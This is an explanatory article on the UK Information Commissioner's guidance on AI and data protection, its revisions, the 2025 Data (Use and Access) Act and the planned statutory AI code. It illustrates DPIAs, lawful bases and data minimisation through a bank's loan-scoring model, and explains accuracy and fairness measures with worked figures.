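# The UK Information Commissioner's Guidance on AI and Data Protection (2020, revised 2023)

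## What the guidance is, what legal weight it has and how practitioners received it

The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* is the main text in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, explains how data protection law applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that use information about people. The ICO published it on 30 July 2020 and released a reorganised edition, with new material on fairness, on 15 March 2023. The 2023 edition runs to more than 130 pages. The ICO wrote the guidance for people responsible for compliance, such as data protection officers, lawyers and risk managers, and for people who build and secure the systems.

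On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions. The ICO was a "corporation sole", which means that all its powers belonged to one office-holder, the Information Commissioner. The new body has a board that decides collectively. DCMS, the government department responsible, said in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers stay the same. Its web address and recent reports still use the initials ICO, which also appear on both editions of the guidance.

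### The basic terms

UK data protection law consists mainly of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which the country kept from European Union law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. Section 3 of the Act defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The guidance does not cover systems that use no personal data, such as one that predicts turbine failures from vibration readings.

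Data protection law gives organisations different duties depending on whether they are controllers or processors. A controller decides what personal data to use and for what purposes. A processor handles the data on a controller's instructions, though it may make some technical choices itself. For example, if a bank scores loan applicants and uses another company only to store its records, the bank is a controller and the company is a processor.

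Both editions rely on a short list of data protection principles. An organisation must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect the data for a stated purpose and keep to that purpose (purpose limitation), use no more than it needs (data minimisation), keep the data correct (accuracy), hold it no longer than necessary (storage limitation) and protect it (security). It must also be able to show that it has done all this (accountability), which is why so much of the guidance concerns documents.

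### From the Big Data report to the 2023 edition

The ICO first covered the subject at length in a report on big data, AI and machine learning, published in 2014 and updated in 2017. *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) describes that report as a strong foundation but adds that new considerations had since arisen about both the risks to people and the measures available against them. From 2019 the ICO developed a framework for auditing AI, and in early 2020 it consulted on a draft of the guidance. Simon McDougall, then a deputy commissioner, described the finished text as two years' work by Professor Reuben Binns and the ICO's AI team. In *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, he wrote that he hoped it would serve as "a roadmap to compliance" for the people who design and build AI systems.

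The guidance is one of three outputs of the ICO's framework for auditing AI, and sets out the ICO's thinking for organisations. Another is a set of audit tools and procedures for the ICO's own investigators, which can include off-site checks, on-site tests, interviews and sometimes the recovery and analysis of evidence, including the AI system itself. The third is a risk toolkit that organisations can use to check their own systems. The toolkit came later, and the barrister Quentin Tannock still listed it as forthcoming in October 2020, when he reviewed the guidance in *AI and Data Protection* (2020) for the Society for Computers and Law. A companion text, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, had appeared in May 2020. The ICO wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, and recommends reading it alongside the guidance.

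The 2020 edition had four parts: accountability and governance; lawful, fair and transparent use; data minimisation and security; and individual rights. In 2023 the ICO split the second part to give each principle its own chapter, so much of what looks new in that edition was already in the 2020 one.

| Part of the 2023 edition | What the ICO changed |
|---|---|
| Accountability and governance | Old chapter, with new points to consider in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the study of risks that the law requires before high-risk uses |
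| Transparency | New chapter and new text, but high-level; the detail stays in *Explaining decisions made with AI* |
| Lawfulness | New chapter made mostly of old text; new material on inferences about people, on affinity groups (people whom a system groups by shared traits) and on special category data such as health or religion |
| Accuracy | New chapter, old text on statistical accuracy (how often a system's outputs are correct) |
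| Fairness | New chapter, old and new text |
| Annex A, on fairness across a system's life | New |
| Glossary | Old, with more than twenty new entries |

The ICO's list of changes does not include the chapter on security and data minimisation or the chapter on individual rights. The introduction to the 2023 edition still describes a text "split into four sections", which fits the 2020 edition but not the longer list of chapters that now follows it. The annex and much of the fairness chapter did not exist in 2021 or 2022, which matters when judging projects from those years.

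The ICO gave several reasons for the revision. UK companies had asked it to clarify what fairness requires of AI. It had promised in its strategic plan, ICO25, to help organisations adopt new technology while protecting vulnerable people. It also wanted to support the "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation on which the government was about to publish a White Paper. The ICO expected to update the text again as technology changed, so it reorganised the chapters around stable legal principles to make that easier.

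### How to read it

The guidance's most useful convention is that it generally uses "must" for what data protection law requires and "should" for good practice that the law does not strictly demand. An organisation that ignores a "should" faces no penalty, in the ICO's words, "as long as you find another way to comply with the law".

Under the accountability principle, an organisation that departs from the guidance's recommendations has to be able to show that its alternative complies with the law, and the ICO's auditors will start from the guidance. A controller that skips a recommended measure would therefore be wise to record why. The ICO presents the guidance as its own interpretation of the law, and it is not a statutory code, so a "must" is only as binding as the legal provision behind it. A controller can argue before a court or tribunal that the ICO has misread that provision.

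The marking is also incomplete. The ICO says only that it "generally" holds, and some sentences use neither verb. For example, organisations are told they "need to comply" with data protection by design, which is a legal duty. Where the wording is unclear, the reader has to check the statute.

The guidance deliberately covers only data protection law. The ICO tells readers that they must look separately at the rules of their own sector and at the Equality Act 2010, the main British statute against discrimination. In his SCL review, Tannock highlighted the ICO's warning that compliance with one body of law "will not guarantee compliance with the other". A lender could satisfy everything in the guidance and still discriminate unlawfully. The ICO also did not set out to write a code of AI ethics, although it notes that some ethical principles have counterparts in data protection law. The guidance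 covers general data protection duties only where AI makes them harder to meet.

Data protection law does not use the term AI, so no duty under it depends on whether a system counts as AI. The ICO concentrates on machine learning, mainly statistical models that learn from large amounts of past data to classify new cases or make predictions about them, such as credit risk. It says much of the guidance also applies to organisations that build ordinary statistical models and would not call them AI. Most of it also applies to the police and the intelligence services, which come under separate parts of the Data Protection Act 2018, and the ICO points out where their rules differ.

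### What lawyers made of it

Tannock called the 2020 edition "helpful and generally pragmatic". He liked its recognition that compliance effort should be proportionate to an organisation's use of AI, and he found the discussion of statistical accuracy useful. He also welcomed the ICO's open treatment of conflicts between duties. For example, a developer may want more personal data to make a model more accurate, while the principle of data minimisation requires limiting that data to what is necessary. He thought the approach would also help software projects that don't use AI.

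Tannock's reservations were about questions the guidance left practitioners to work out alone. Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, one of a fixed list of legal grounds, and he noted that the ICO did not go into great detail on how to choose one. It dealt with consent briefly and otherwise stressed the test for "legitimate interests", the ground on which AI developers often rely. He found its outline of how to manage the risk of discrimination useful, but found nothing on how to demonstrate that a system complies with the Equality Act. He also thought it hard to tell controllers from processors when a system runs on a cloud provider's machines. A supplier that decides how to test and update a model might become a controller without noticing, and he called the situations where this could happen "legion". He looked to the ICO's promised separate guidance on cloud computing for an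 answer.

The 2023 edition met these points only in part. The lawfulness chapter gained material on inferences and special category data, but the ICO's list of changes includes nothing new on how to choose a lawful basis. The fairness chapter now separates data protection fairness from discrimination in the legal sense, so readers can at least see where the ICO's advice stops. The guidance still does not cover proof of compliance with the Equality Act, and it is hard to see how the ICO could have supplied it, since another regulator is responsible for equality law.

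Lawyers at Taylor Wessing (2023) viewed the revised text favourably. They called it "principles based", like much ICO guidance, and thought an organisation that gets the principles right at the outset is likely to "future proof" its use of AI as far as anyone can. They also reminded clients that the UK had no equivalent of the EU's draft AI Act, so regulation of AI depended on existing law and existing regulators. Their view has some merit, but guidance built on principles leaves organisations to do the hard balancing themselves. The requests from industry that led to the 2023 edition suggest that companies had wanted firmer direction, at least on fairness, than the 2020 edition gave them. Tannock and Taylor Wessing both write for organisations that have to comply, and say little about whether the people whose data goes into these systems get enough protection.

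### The guidance after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, amended both the UK GDPR and the 2018 Act. In a notice on the landing page of its *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023), the ICO said the guidance was "under review and may be subject to change" because of the new Act. That notice was still up in January 2026, above the text of March 2023. By July 2026 the ICO had a different notice on the introductory page, *About this guidance*, saying that all the Act's data protection provisions were now in force. The ICO had not withdrawn the guidance, and in June its general AI page, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed both the guidance and the risk toolkit.

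The guidance was not updated when the law changed. Most of the reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). They include new rules on automated decisions, which replace the version of Article 22 explained in the 2023 edition.

### The statutory code

By then the ICO had committed to a text with more legal force than the guidance, a statutory code of practice for public and private organisations that develop or use AI. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, met the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, on 17 March 2025 to agree what his office would do for economic growth, and Local Government Lawyer reported that the code was on the list.

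The power to require such a code comes from *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act, which inserted section 124A into the Data Protection Act 2018. A minister first makes regulations that describe the kind of data use the code must cover. The regulator must then consult the minister and any trade associations, members of the public and representative groups it considers appropriate, and a panel considers the draft. The code then goes before Parliament. If Parliament blocks it, the regulator must prepare another version.

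For AI, ministers made those regulations (SI 2026/425) on 16 April 2026, and they came into force on 12 May. The regulator must now give guidance on good practice in handling personal data when developing and using AI and automated decision-making systems, with specific guidance on children's data. It must also produce an impact assessment with the code, as Digital Watch noted in *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The panel may not look at anything that touches national security. The regulations do not define AI, and the minister, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee that this was deliberate. He explained in a letter, which Beyond the Vote summarised in *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), that no single definition commands agreement and that the regulator should be free to address what it sees fit.

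Murray called codes of this kind "authoritative, non-binding guidance", while Arnold & Porter's lawyers described the coming code as "a materially different order of obligation from non-binding guidance". Both descriptions have some basis in section 127 of the 2018 Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018). Nobody can take a lender to court solely for departing from a provision of the code. But if an applicant sues the lender for breaking the UK GDPR, the applicant can put the code in evidence, and the court must take into account any provision that was in force at the time and that it considers relevant. The regulator has the same duty when it carries out its own functions under data protection law. A court that takes a provision into account may still decide against it. The practical difference from the present guidance is that section 127 does not require a court to consider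 that guidance.

The code's expected arrival has slipped. In spring 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May, in *New ICO guidance on ADM*, still expected it that year, while Reed Smith's lawyers, in *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, saw no indication of a timetable even for a draft. By August Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Meanwhile, the ICO (2026) consulted on draft non-statutory guidance about automated decisions between 31 March and 29 May, and Reed Smith expected the responses to feed into the code as well. In its May response to the government on AI-powered innovation, the ICO (2026) listed the code among its work for 2026/27, along with guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. On 13 November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's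 guidance products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" and said that the report's findings would inform the code.

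## Planning an AI system: risks, responsibilities, legal basis and data

Suppose a bank wants a machine learning model to help it approve or refuse personal loans. It would train the model on records of past customers, including their age, income, occupation and location, and whether they repaid. The model would then estimate each new applicant's risk of default. The ICO uses almost the same example to show that such a system handles personal data both in training and each time it makes a prediction. The bank therefore does most of its legal work before it copies any records into a training set.

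### The impact assessment

The bank has to start with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires one when an organisation uses systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, as the bank plans to do. It also requires one for large-scale use of special category data and for large-scale monitoring of public places. The ICO expects the "vast majority" of AI uses to need a DPIA, and a controller that thinks its system is an exception must document why.

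Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents: a systematic description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures to address them. For the bank, the description would cover where the data comes from, how many people it concerns, the model's margins of error and the point at which staff can overturn a refusal. The bank must also seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, unless it has a good reason not to. It then scores each risk for likelihood and severity, and records its response and how much risk remains.

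In the chapter it expanded in 2023, the ICO says a DPIA should show that the controller considered less risky ways to achieve the same purpose, and why it rejected them. If the bank already uses a simple points-based scorecard, it should explain why the scorecard is inadequate. The ICO words this as a "should", but a bank that hadn't considered alternatives would struggle to complete the necessity assessment, which the law requires. The chapter also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocative harm comes from how a system distributes goods and opportunities, for example if the bank's model refuses a disproportionate number of women. Representational harm comes from demeaning or stereotyping a group, as when image recognition software puts racist labels on someone's holiday photos.

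A bank need not remove every risk, but if it can't sufficiently reduce a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. It must also keep the DPIA under review, because applicants and their behaviour change over time.

The case of My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat, best shows how the regulator reads a DPIA. Snap launched the chatbot to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023, three days after the date on its first DPIA, and to all UK users on 19 April. In October 2023 the Commissioner threatened, in a preliminary enforcement notice, to stop Snap using UK users' data for the chatbot. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), he had provisionally found that Snap met none of the four requirements for a DPIA's contents. For example, Snap had not properly assessed the risks of targeting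 13- to 17-year-olds with marketing, or explained why it had removed an in-app warning against sharing sensitive information. The law firm Anthony Collins, in *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, pointed to a cursory risk table that gave no reasons for its ratings.

In four successive versions of that table, Snap also recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted", which on its face meant that it should have consulted the regulator. A senior executive testified that Snap had actually concluded the risk was "medium" and that nobody had noticed the mistake. The ICO accepted this explanation but remarked on how often such an important error had recurred. Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed DPIA in November 2023, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without an enforcement notice.

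Snap ran the chatbot for almost nine months before it produced a DPIA that satisfied the regulator, and it never had to switch the chatbot off. That is a mild outcome, although the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) presented the case as a warning to assess risks before launch. In the decision, the Commissioner acknowledged that his general guidance on DPIAs is not legally binding, but he used it throughout to explain why the fifth version of Snap's DPIA complied. The bank should expect an investigator to use ICO guidance in the same way.

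### Who is responsible when a supplier is involved

If the bank buys in part of the system, it has to work out who is the controller for each operation. The contract's labels don't settle this. What matters is who really takes the main decisions, which include whose data to collect and how long to keep it. The ICO illustrates the test with three kinds of supplier:

- **Cloud tools.** The bank rents computing power and standard machine learning tools and builds a model from its own data. The bank is the controller. The supplier is probably a processor, even though it chose the programming languages and designed the interface.
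- **Predictions through an API.** The supplier trains its own model, and the bank sends it applicants' details through an API, a connection between programs, and gets scores back. The supplier is probably a controller for the training. For the scoring, the bank is more likely to be the controller and the supplier its processor.
- **Isolated client models.** The supplier keeps a separate model for each client, and the bank decides whether to improve its own with its customers' data. The bank is the sole controller as long as the separation is "complete and auditable".

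Many real arrangements fall between these, as Tannock pointed out. A supplier might choose which customer details the model uses or how to weigh wrongly refused loans against bad debts. The ICO says choices like these could make an organisation a controller, but leaves the details to later guidance. In the 2023 edition, it still says it will explore the question in a review of cloud computing guidance "in 2021". Until there is a firmer answer, the bank can best protect itself by recording who makes each of these decisions.

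If the bank buys a system, it still has to evaluate for itself any compromises in the product, such as how much data the system needs, and state its requirements when it buys. If it can't tell whether a product complies, the ICO recommends, as good practice, that it choose another.

### Choosing a lawful basis

The bank must split its plans into separate operations and identify a purpose and a lawful basis for each. The ICO generally treats development and deployment as separate purposes because the circumstances and risks differ. Training a model may not directly affect the past customers whose data it uses, but the finished model affects whether a new applicant gets a loan.

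The bank might rely on performance of a contract to score that applicant, since this basis includes steps that a person requests before entering a contract. But the scoring must be objectively necessary, and the basis fails if the bank could provide the same service less intrusively. This basis rarely covers training. A model learns from so many records that leaving one person out makes almost no difference, so the bank doesn't need to train it on that person's data to perform their contract. If the bank relies on consent instead, people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, and the more uses the bank has in mind, the harder it is to make consent specific and informed.

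That leaves legitimate interests as the likeliest basis for training. It has a three-part test:

1. **Purpose.** The bank identifies a legitimate interest, such as predicting defaults more accurately.
2. **Necessity.** It shows that it needs the data to achieve this. The mere possibility that a customer detail might improve predictions is not enough.
3. **Balancing.** It weighs its interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned, including whether they would expect this use.

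The bank records the answers in a legitimate interests assessment and revisits it as its plans become more specific. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* says that controllers can potentially rely on any lawful basis for automated decisions if they apply safeguards, but that special category data remains more protected. The 2023 edition's warning that the rules on such decisions could narrow the choice of basis at deployment is therefore out of date for most data.

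### Reusing old records after the 2025 Act

The past customers gave the bank their details to get a loan, so training a model on those details is probably a new purpose. The purpose limitation principle requires a new purpose to be compatible with the original one. The 2025 Act put this compatibility test into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

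Article 8A automatically treats some new purposes as compatible. These include uses to which the person has newly consented, research and statistics that meet certain safeguards, and the purposes listed in Annex 2. The Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data Use and Access Act* describes the Annex 2 purposes as similar to the Act's "recognised legitimate interests", with legal obligations added. None of these plainly covers a commercial lending model, so the bank would have to assess compatibility itself. It must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the processing, the possible consequences for people and any safeguards. A credit model trained on loan records has a good chance of passing, but a model that picks targets for holiday advertising would be much less likely to pass.

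Article 8A also treats processing as compatible if its purpose is to ensure or demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles. This appears to help a bank that wants to use old records to check whether its model is fair.

The rules are stricter if the bank originally relied on consent. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* explains that a controller can't then rely on its own compatibility assessment and will usually need fresh consent. Even a compatible new purpose needs its own lawful basis. Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined* describes the change as a move away from "risk-averse minimisation" towards structured reuse. The change looks smaller for an ordinary lender, since the factors in the compatibility assessment closely follow those in the law before the Act.

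The Act also created a seventh lawful basis, recognised legitimate interest (Mayer Brown, *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest*, 2026). It covers defined purposes in the public interest, which do not obviously include deciding whom to lend to for profit. Critchley and Erskine-Fox, in *Navigating the new ‘recognised legitimate interest’ lawful basis of public task disclosure*, describe a mixed reception, because the new basis reduces paperwork but its scope is "potentially underwhelming". The bank still has to pass the ordinary three-part test for its lending model.

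### When an inference is personal data

A credit score is an inference, and it is personal data if it relates to someone the bank can identify. This remains true even if the bank sorts people into affinity groups. For example, a model might learn that young renters who change jobs often are more likely to default. Data protection law applies when the bank trains the model on past customers' data, and again when it links that pattern to a particular applicant, even if the applicant's data was never in the training set.

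Inferences about matters such as health, religion or ethnic origin may be special category data. Controllers need an extra legal condition under Article 9 to process such data, including when a bank wants to use it to test for bias. The ICO considers an inference likely to be special category data if the controller can infer the information or intends to. The same applies if the controller intends to treat someone differently because of the inference, even if the inference is very uncertain.

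The position is less clear when a model picks up such a trait without anyone intending it, as might happen in cities where postcodes closely track ethnic origin. The 2023 edition makes special category status depend partly on whether the controller infers the trait deliberately, but also suggests that being able to infer it may be enough. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) states more plainly that a controller's intention is irrelevant to whether it is handling special category data, except where someone could infer a protected trait from the information but the controller does not intend to. On that reading, the bank's postcodes stay outside Article 9. I doubt the exception would help much in a discrimination claim, though, and a bank that discovers the pattern and keeps exploiting it may struggle to prove that it had no such intention.

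### What to tell people, and when

The bank's privacy notice must give its purposes, the lawful basis for them, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it.

The deadline for giving people privacy information depends on where their data comes from. If applicants supply it themselves, the ICO says the bank must give them this information when it collects the data, before it trains a model on the data or applies one to them. If the data comes from elsewhere, such as a credit reference agency, the bank must inform them within a reasonable period of at most a month, or sooner if it contacts them or passes the data on before then. If the bank wants to reuse past customers' records, it must update its privacy information before the new use begins, unless an exemption applies.

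### Using less data

The ICO says data scientists tend to collect as much data as possible and see later what proves useful. This habit conflicts with the data minimisation principle, although the principle doesn't forbid large datasets. Finding out later that a detail predicts loan default does not justify having collected it. The ICO describes several techniques that can help, though all have limits.

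| Technique | What the bank would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Keep only the customer details that are relevant to predicting default | Goes only some way towards meeting the legal duty |
| Added noise | Change some values at random, so that individual records are unreliable but overall patterns survive | The more noise, the less the model can learn |
| Synthetic data | Train on artificial customers who resemble real ones | Usually needs real data to begin with, and a very unusual customer may still be recognisable |
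| Federated learning | Train alongside other banks, with each keeping its own records and sharing only what its model has learned | The shared updates can reveal personal information, and the banks may be joint controllers |
| Local inference | Run the model on the applicant's own device | The model must be small enough, and the bank remains a controller |

Local inference suits the ICO's example, a news app that picks stories on the user's phone, better than it suits a bank that has to check what loan applicants claim. These techniques also do not remove other risks, such as attacks that extract training data from a finished model. Deleting old data is simpler. If the model uses only the last 12 months of data, the bank's retention policy should require anything older to be deleted.

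### Recording a trade-off

The bank might test one version of its model with 40 details about each customer and another with 15, and find that the larger one predicts defaults slightly better. The ICO advises using the smaller one anyway if it is accurate enough for the purpose.

Whichever it chooses, the bank should document the decision to an auditable standard. The record would set out the risks to customers, how the bank compared the models, why it adopted or rejected techniques such as added noise, the criteria for the final decision, and how the result fits the bank's overall risk appetite. Someone independent of the project should approve the decision, and the bank should review it regularly. If the choice forms part of a DPIA or a legitimate interests assessment, the bank "must" record it there.

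Mathematical methods such as differential privacy can help with part of this by measuring how far a model depends on any one person's data. But differential privacy can't measure how much being identified would matter to a customer, and the ICO considers it hard to apply well in practice. The bank still has to justify its judgement in words, and it should be ready to halt the project if it can't find a balance that complies with the law.

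### Generative AI: scraped data

The ICO wrote most of this advice for models like the bank's, which have one task and a known set of records. Generative AI models, which produce text or images, learn from vast amounts of material, much of it copied automatically from web pages (web scraping). In 2024 the ICO held a five-part consultation on how the law applies to these models. It received responses from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public, and published its conclusions that December.

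The ICO confirmed that legitimate interests is the only realistic lawful basis for scraping. A developer has no relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, so it can't get valid consent and has no contract with them. The Law Society had agreed in its *Call for evidence response*, and thought developers could in principle meet the legitimate interests test with the right safeguards.

The ICO became stricter about how developers justify using scraped data to train generative AI. The law firm Cooley described its earlier position as "seemingly highly permissive". The ICO initially thought that most generative AI training probably needed scraped data. Publishers and other creative businesses replied that developers could license data instead, and the ICO now expects developers to explain why they can't use another source. It also called scraping "invisible processing", because people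 who don't know that a developer has their data can't exercise their rights over it. Developers who tell people too little are therefore likely to struggle with the balancing test.

The ICO did not say that scraping for training is unlawful, and it complained that it had received little verifiable evidence on whether safeguards work. It left open a lawful basis for scraping, but many developers may not meet the requirements.

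The ICO kept its position that building a generative model and building an application on top of it are separate purposes. This extends the split between development and deployment. The ICO had warned in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" would make it hard to show why particular data is needed.

### Generative AI: roles

The consultation changed more for a customer like the bank. Suppose the bank pays for access to a large language model to summarise the documents that applicants upload. The API example in the 2023 edition suggests that the bank is the controller for this and the supplier its processor. But in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO thought that the two companies would often be joint controllers if the model is "closed-access", meaning that customers can't inspect or change its inner workings.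 This is because the developer has already chosen the training data, the design and the safety measures, which partly determine what happens to the applicants' data. The bank can either get enough information from the developer to take real control, or recognise that it lacks control over part of the processing and identify who has it.

Developers objected that they don't control what their customers do with a model. The law firm Cripps accepted that companies often mislabel their roles, but feared that dividing up the duties could be "unworkable in practice". The ICO replied that joint controllers need not share every duty equally, and kept its position. Only 16 organisations had responded, and the ICO did not supply the further worked examples that many of them wanted. Its reasoning seems right to me where the customer can't see how the model works, but it assumes that a bank can negotiate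 with a much larger developer. One trade body warned that the stronger party might push its obligations onto the weaker one.

The same answer could apply beyond generative AI. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know* recommends the analysis of roles for complex supply chains in general, which would include many bought-in credit models. The ICO promised to add its conclusions to the core guidance, but the 2023 text still contains the older examples, so the bank has to read both.

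The ICO says that a developer that uses a customer's data to improve its own model is a controller for that use, because it is pursuing its own purpose. It rejected the suggestion from some respondents that the developer remains a processor because the customer benefits too. Before signing a contract, the bank should find out whether the supplier trains on what applicants upload.

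## Testing the system for accuracy and fairness

Once the bank has trained its model, it has to find out how often the model is wrong, who is harmed by its mistakes and whether the bank can justify them.

### Accuracy in law and in statistics

The legal duty to keep personal data accurate is separate from statistical accuracy, which is how often a model's outputs are correct. In credit scoring, for example, the duty applies to both the income figure that goes into the model and the score that comes out, but the ICO says the duty does not require a model to be right every time.

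The ICO advises organisations to record an AI system's predictions as statistically informed guesses, along with the system that produced them and the source of the data. If a bank records that a model estimated a 30% risk of default, the entry stays true whatever the applicant does, whereas "will default" would be an error in the file of someone who would have repaid. If the bank later finds that the data was wrong or the model flawed, it should record that too. An applicant may ask the bank to add evidence against the estimate, so that staff who rely on the file see both.

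Even with careful labelling, the fairness principle requires the model to be accurate enough for its purpose and the bank to allow for mistakes when it acts on a score. The ICO sets no minimum level of accuracy, but it warns that some systems are too inaccurate to justify using them. A bank that buys a model should test the supplier's accuracy claims.

### Counting the mistakes

A single accuracy figure can mislead. In the ICO's example, 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, so a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. A bank that predicts whether applicants will repay loans needs to count two kinds of error separately. If "will repay" is the positive prediction, a false positive means lending to someone who defaults, and a false negative means refusing someone who would have repaid.

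Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. For a loan model, this is the share of approved applicants who repay. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model finds. In the loan example, it measures what share of the applicants who would repay are approved. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
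| Would repay, approved | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 300 |

In group A, precision is 720 out of 760, or 95%, and recall is 720 out of 800, or 90%. In group B, recall is also 90%, but precision is 450 out of 650, or 69%. Raising one measure usually lowers the other. If the bank lowers the score needed for a loan, it refuses fewer good borrowers but lends to more people who default. The ICO leaves the balance to the bank, which should prioritise avoiding the errors that do people the most serious harm.

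In Annex A, which covers fairness, the ICO wrongly equates precision with specificity and suggests that a hospital might prioritise precision in diagnosis "to avoid false negatives" (page 125 of the March 2023 PDF). Specificity is the share of negative cases that a system correctly identifies. In group A it is 80% (160 out of 200), while precision is 95%. The calculation of precision doesn't include false negatives. A hospital that wants to avoid missing tumours needs high recall, and it could miss more of them if it followed the annex. The ICO defines precision and recall correctly in its accuracy chapter and glossary.

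A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can measure precision from the loans it makes, but it has to estimate recall. Old records have the same gap, since they show repayment only for people the bank accepted at the time. An auditor who sees a recall figure for a lending model should ask how the bank estimated it.

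Test results also go out of date, which the ICO calls drift. The applicants may change, for example if the bank starts to attract students. The mix of outcomes may change, so that the model approves a growing share of applicants. Or the link between a customer detail and repayment may weaken, for example if a secure occupation becomes precarious. The bank should decide and record in advance how much deterioration will lead it to consider retraining the model. It should check for drift more often when a wrong decision can do more harm.

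### What "fair" means

The ICO defines fairness in data protection broadly. An organisation should use personal data only in ways that people would reasonably expect, and never in ways that have unjustified adverse effects on them. Fairness therefore covers both how the bank handles the data and what happens to applicants as a result.

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that measures how a model's predictions or errors differ between groups. Its measures can show that a model treats women worse than men, but they can't explain why or establish that using the model is fair overall. For example, an employer can measure whether its software shortlists too many women or too many men, but this doesn't show whether the terms of the job are fair.

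The ICO also distinguishes bias from discrimination. It describes bias as a trait of decision-making, whether by people, institutions or AI, and discrimination as the adverse effects that result. But in Annex A it also uses "bias" for faults in data, such as an unrepresentative sample.

Discrimination in this sense can be lawful under the Equality Act. The ICO says that the bank's model "would appear to be discriminatory" if it tends to give women lower scores, but the bank may have a defence if using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Separately, any use of personal data in AI that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the fairness principle in data protection law. The ICO also expects organisations to consider unfair outcomes for groups that the Equality Act does not protect. It refers organisations to the Equality and Human Rights Commission for their duties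 under the Act.

### Choosing a fairness measure

Annex A uses lending to explain two measures of algorithmic fairness. Equality of opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The example model meets this measure because it approves 90% of those who would repay in both groups. Equalised odds also requires people who would default to have the same chance of approval in each group. The model fails to meet it because it approves 20% of those who would default in group A and 40% in group B.

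On page 111 of the PDF, the ICO wrongly says that equalised odds goes beyond equality of opportunity by also requiring people who would repay to have the same chance, in every group, of a wrong prediction that they will default. Equality of opportunity already guarantees this, because a model that approves 90% of good borrowers in both groups must refuse 10% in both. On the ICO's wording, the model would satisfy equalised odds even though it approves defaulters in group B at twice the rate of the other group. That difference matters to applicants too, since a loan they can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. In November 2024, the web version of Annex A (ICO, 2023) still contained both this mistake and the one about precision.

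Suppose the bank improves its data on group B and cuts the number of defaulters it approves there from 200 to 100. Equalised odds now holds, but the approval rates move further apart.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, of those who would default | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Approved, of all applicants | 76% | 65% | 55% |
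| Precision | 95% | 69% | 82% |

The approval rates differ because the groups' repayment rates differ. A group's approval rate is the share who would repay times their chance of approval, plus the share who would default times theirs. For group A that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and for group B it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. When repayment rates differ, a model can satisfy equalised odds and approve both groups at the same rate only if it is equally likely to approve people who would repay and people who would default. To raise group B's approval rate to 76%, the bank would have to lend to at least 260 people who would default.

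The ICO acknowledges that fairness measures can conflict. It advises organisations to record which measure they chose, why it suits their purpose and what they gave up. This is reasonable because the guidance covers hospitals and employers as well as banks, and the right measure depends on the harm at stake. But two banks with identical results could choose different measures, justify them convincingly and reach opposite conclusions about whether their models are fair. An auditor could test each bank's reasoning, but the ICO sets no numerical threshold to check the results against.

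Equal error rates also don't make an otherwise unfair use lawful. The ICO gives the example of a private company that runs live facial recognition in a public place, scanning thousands of people a day without the necessary safeguards or a DPIA. Even if the system were equally accurate for every ethnic group, the company would still be breaking the law, because it has not shown that it should be collecting these people's data at all. Similarly, a bank could approve equal shares of two groups but still treat vulnerable customers unfairly by offering them punitive terms they can't sustain.

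### Why removing gender is not enough

Deleting gender from the bank's records, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", may not prevent bias, because other details can act as proxies for gender. If more women than men work part-time, a model can use working hours to reproduce much of the pattern it would have found using gender. This is more likely with machine learning than with simpler statistics, because a model may combine many details that look harmless on their own. Deleting gender also makes it harder for the bank to check whether women get lower scores.

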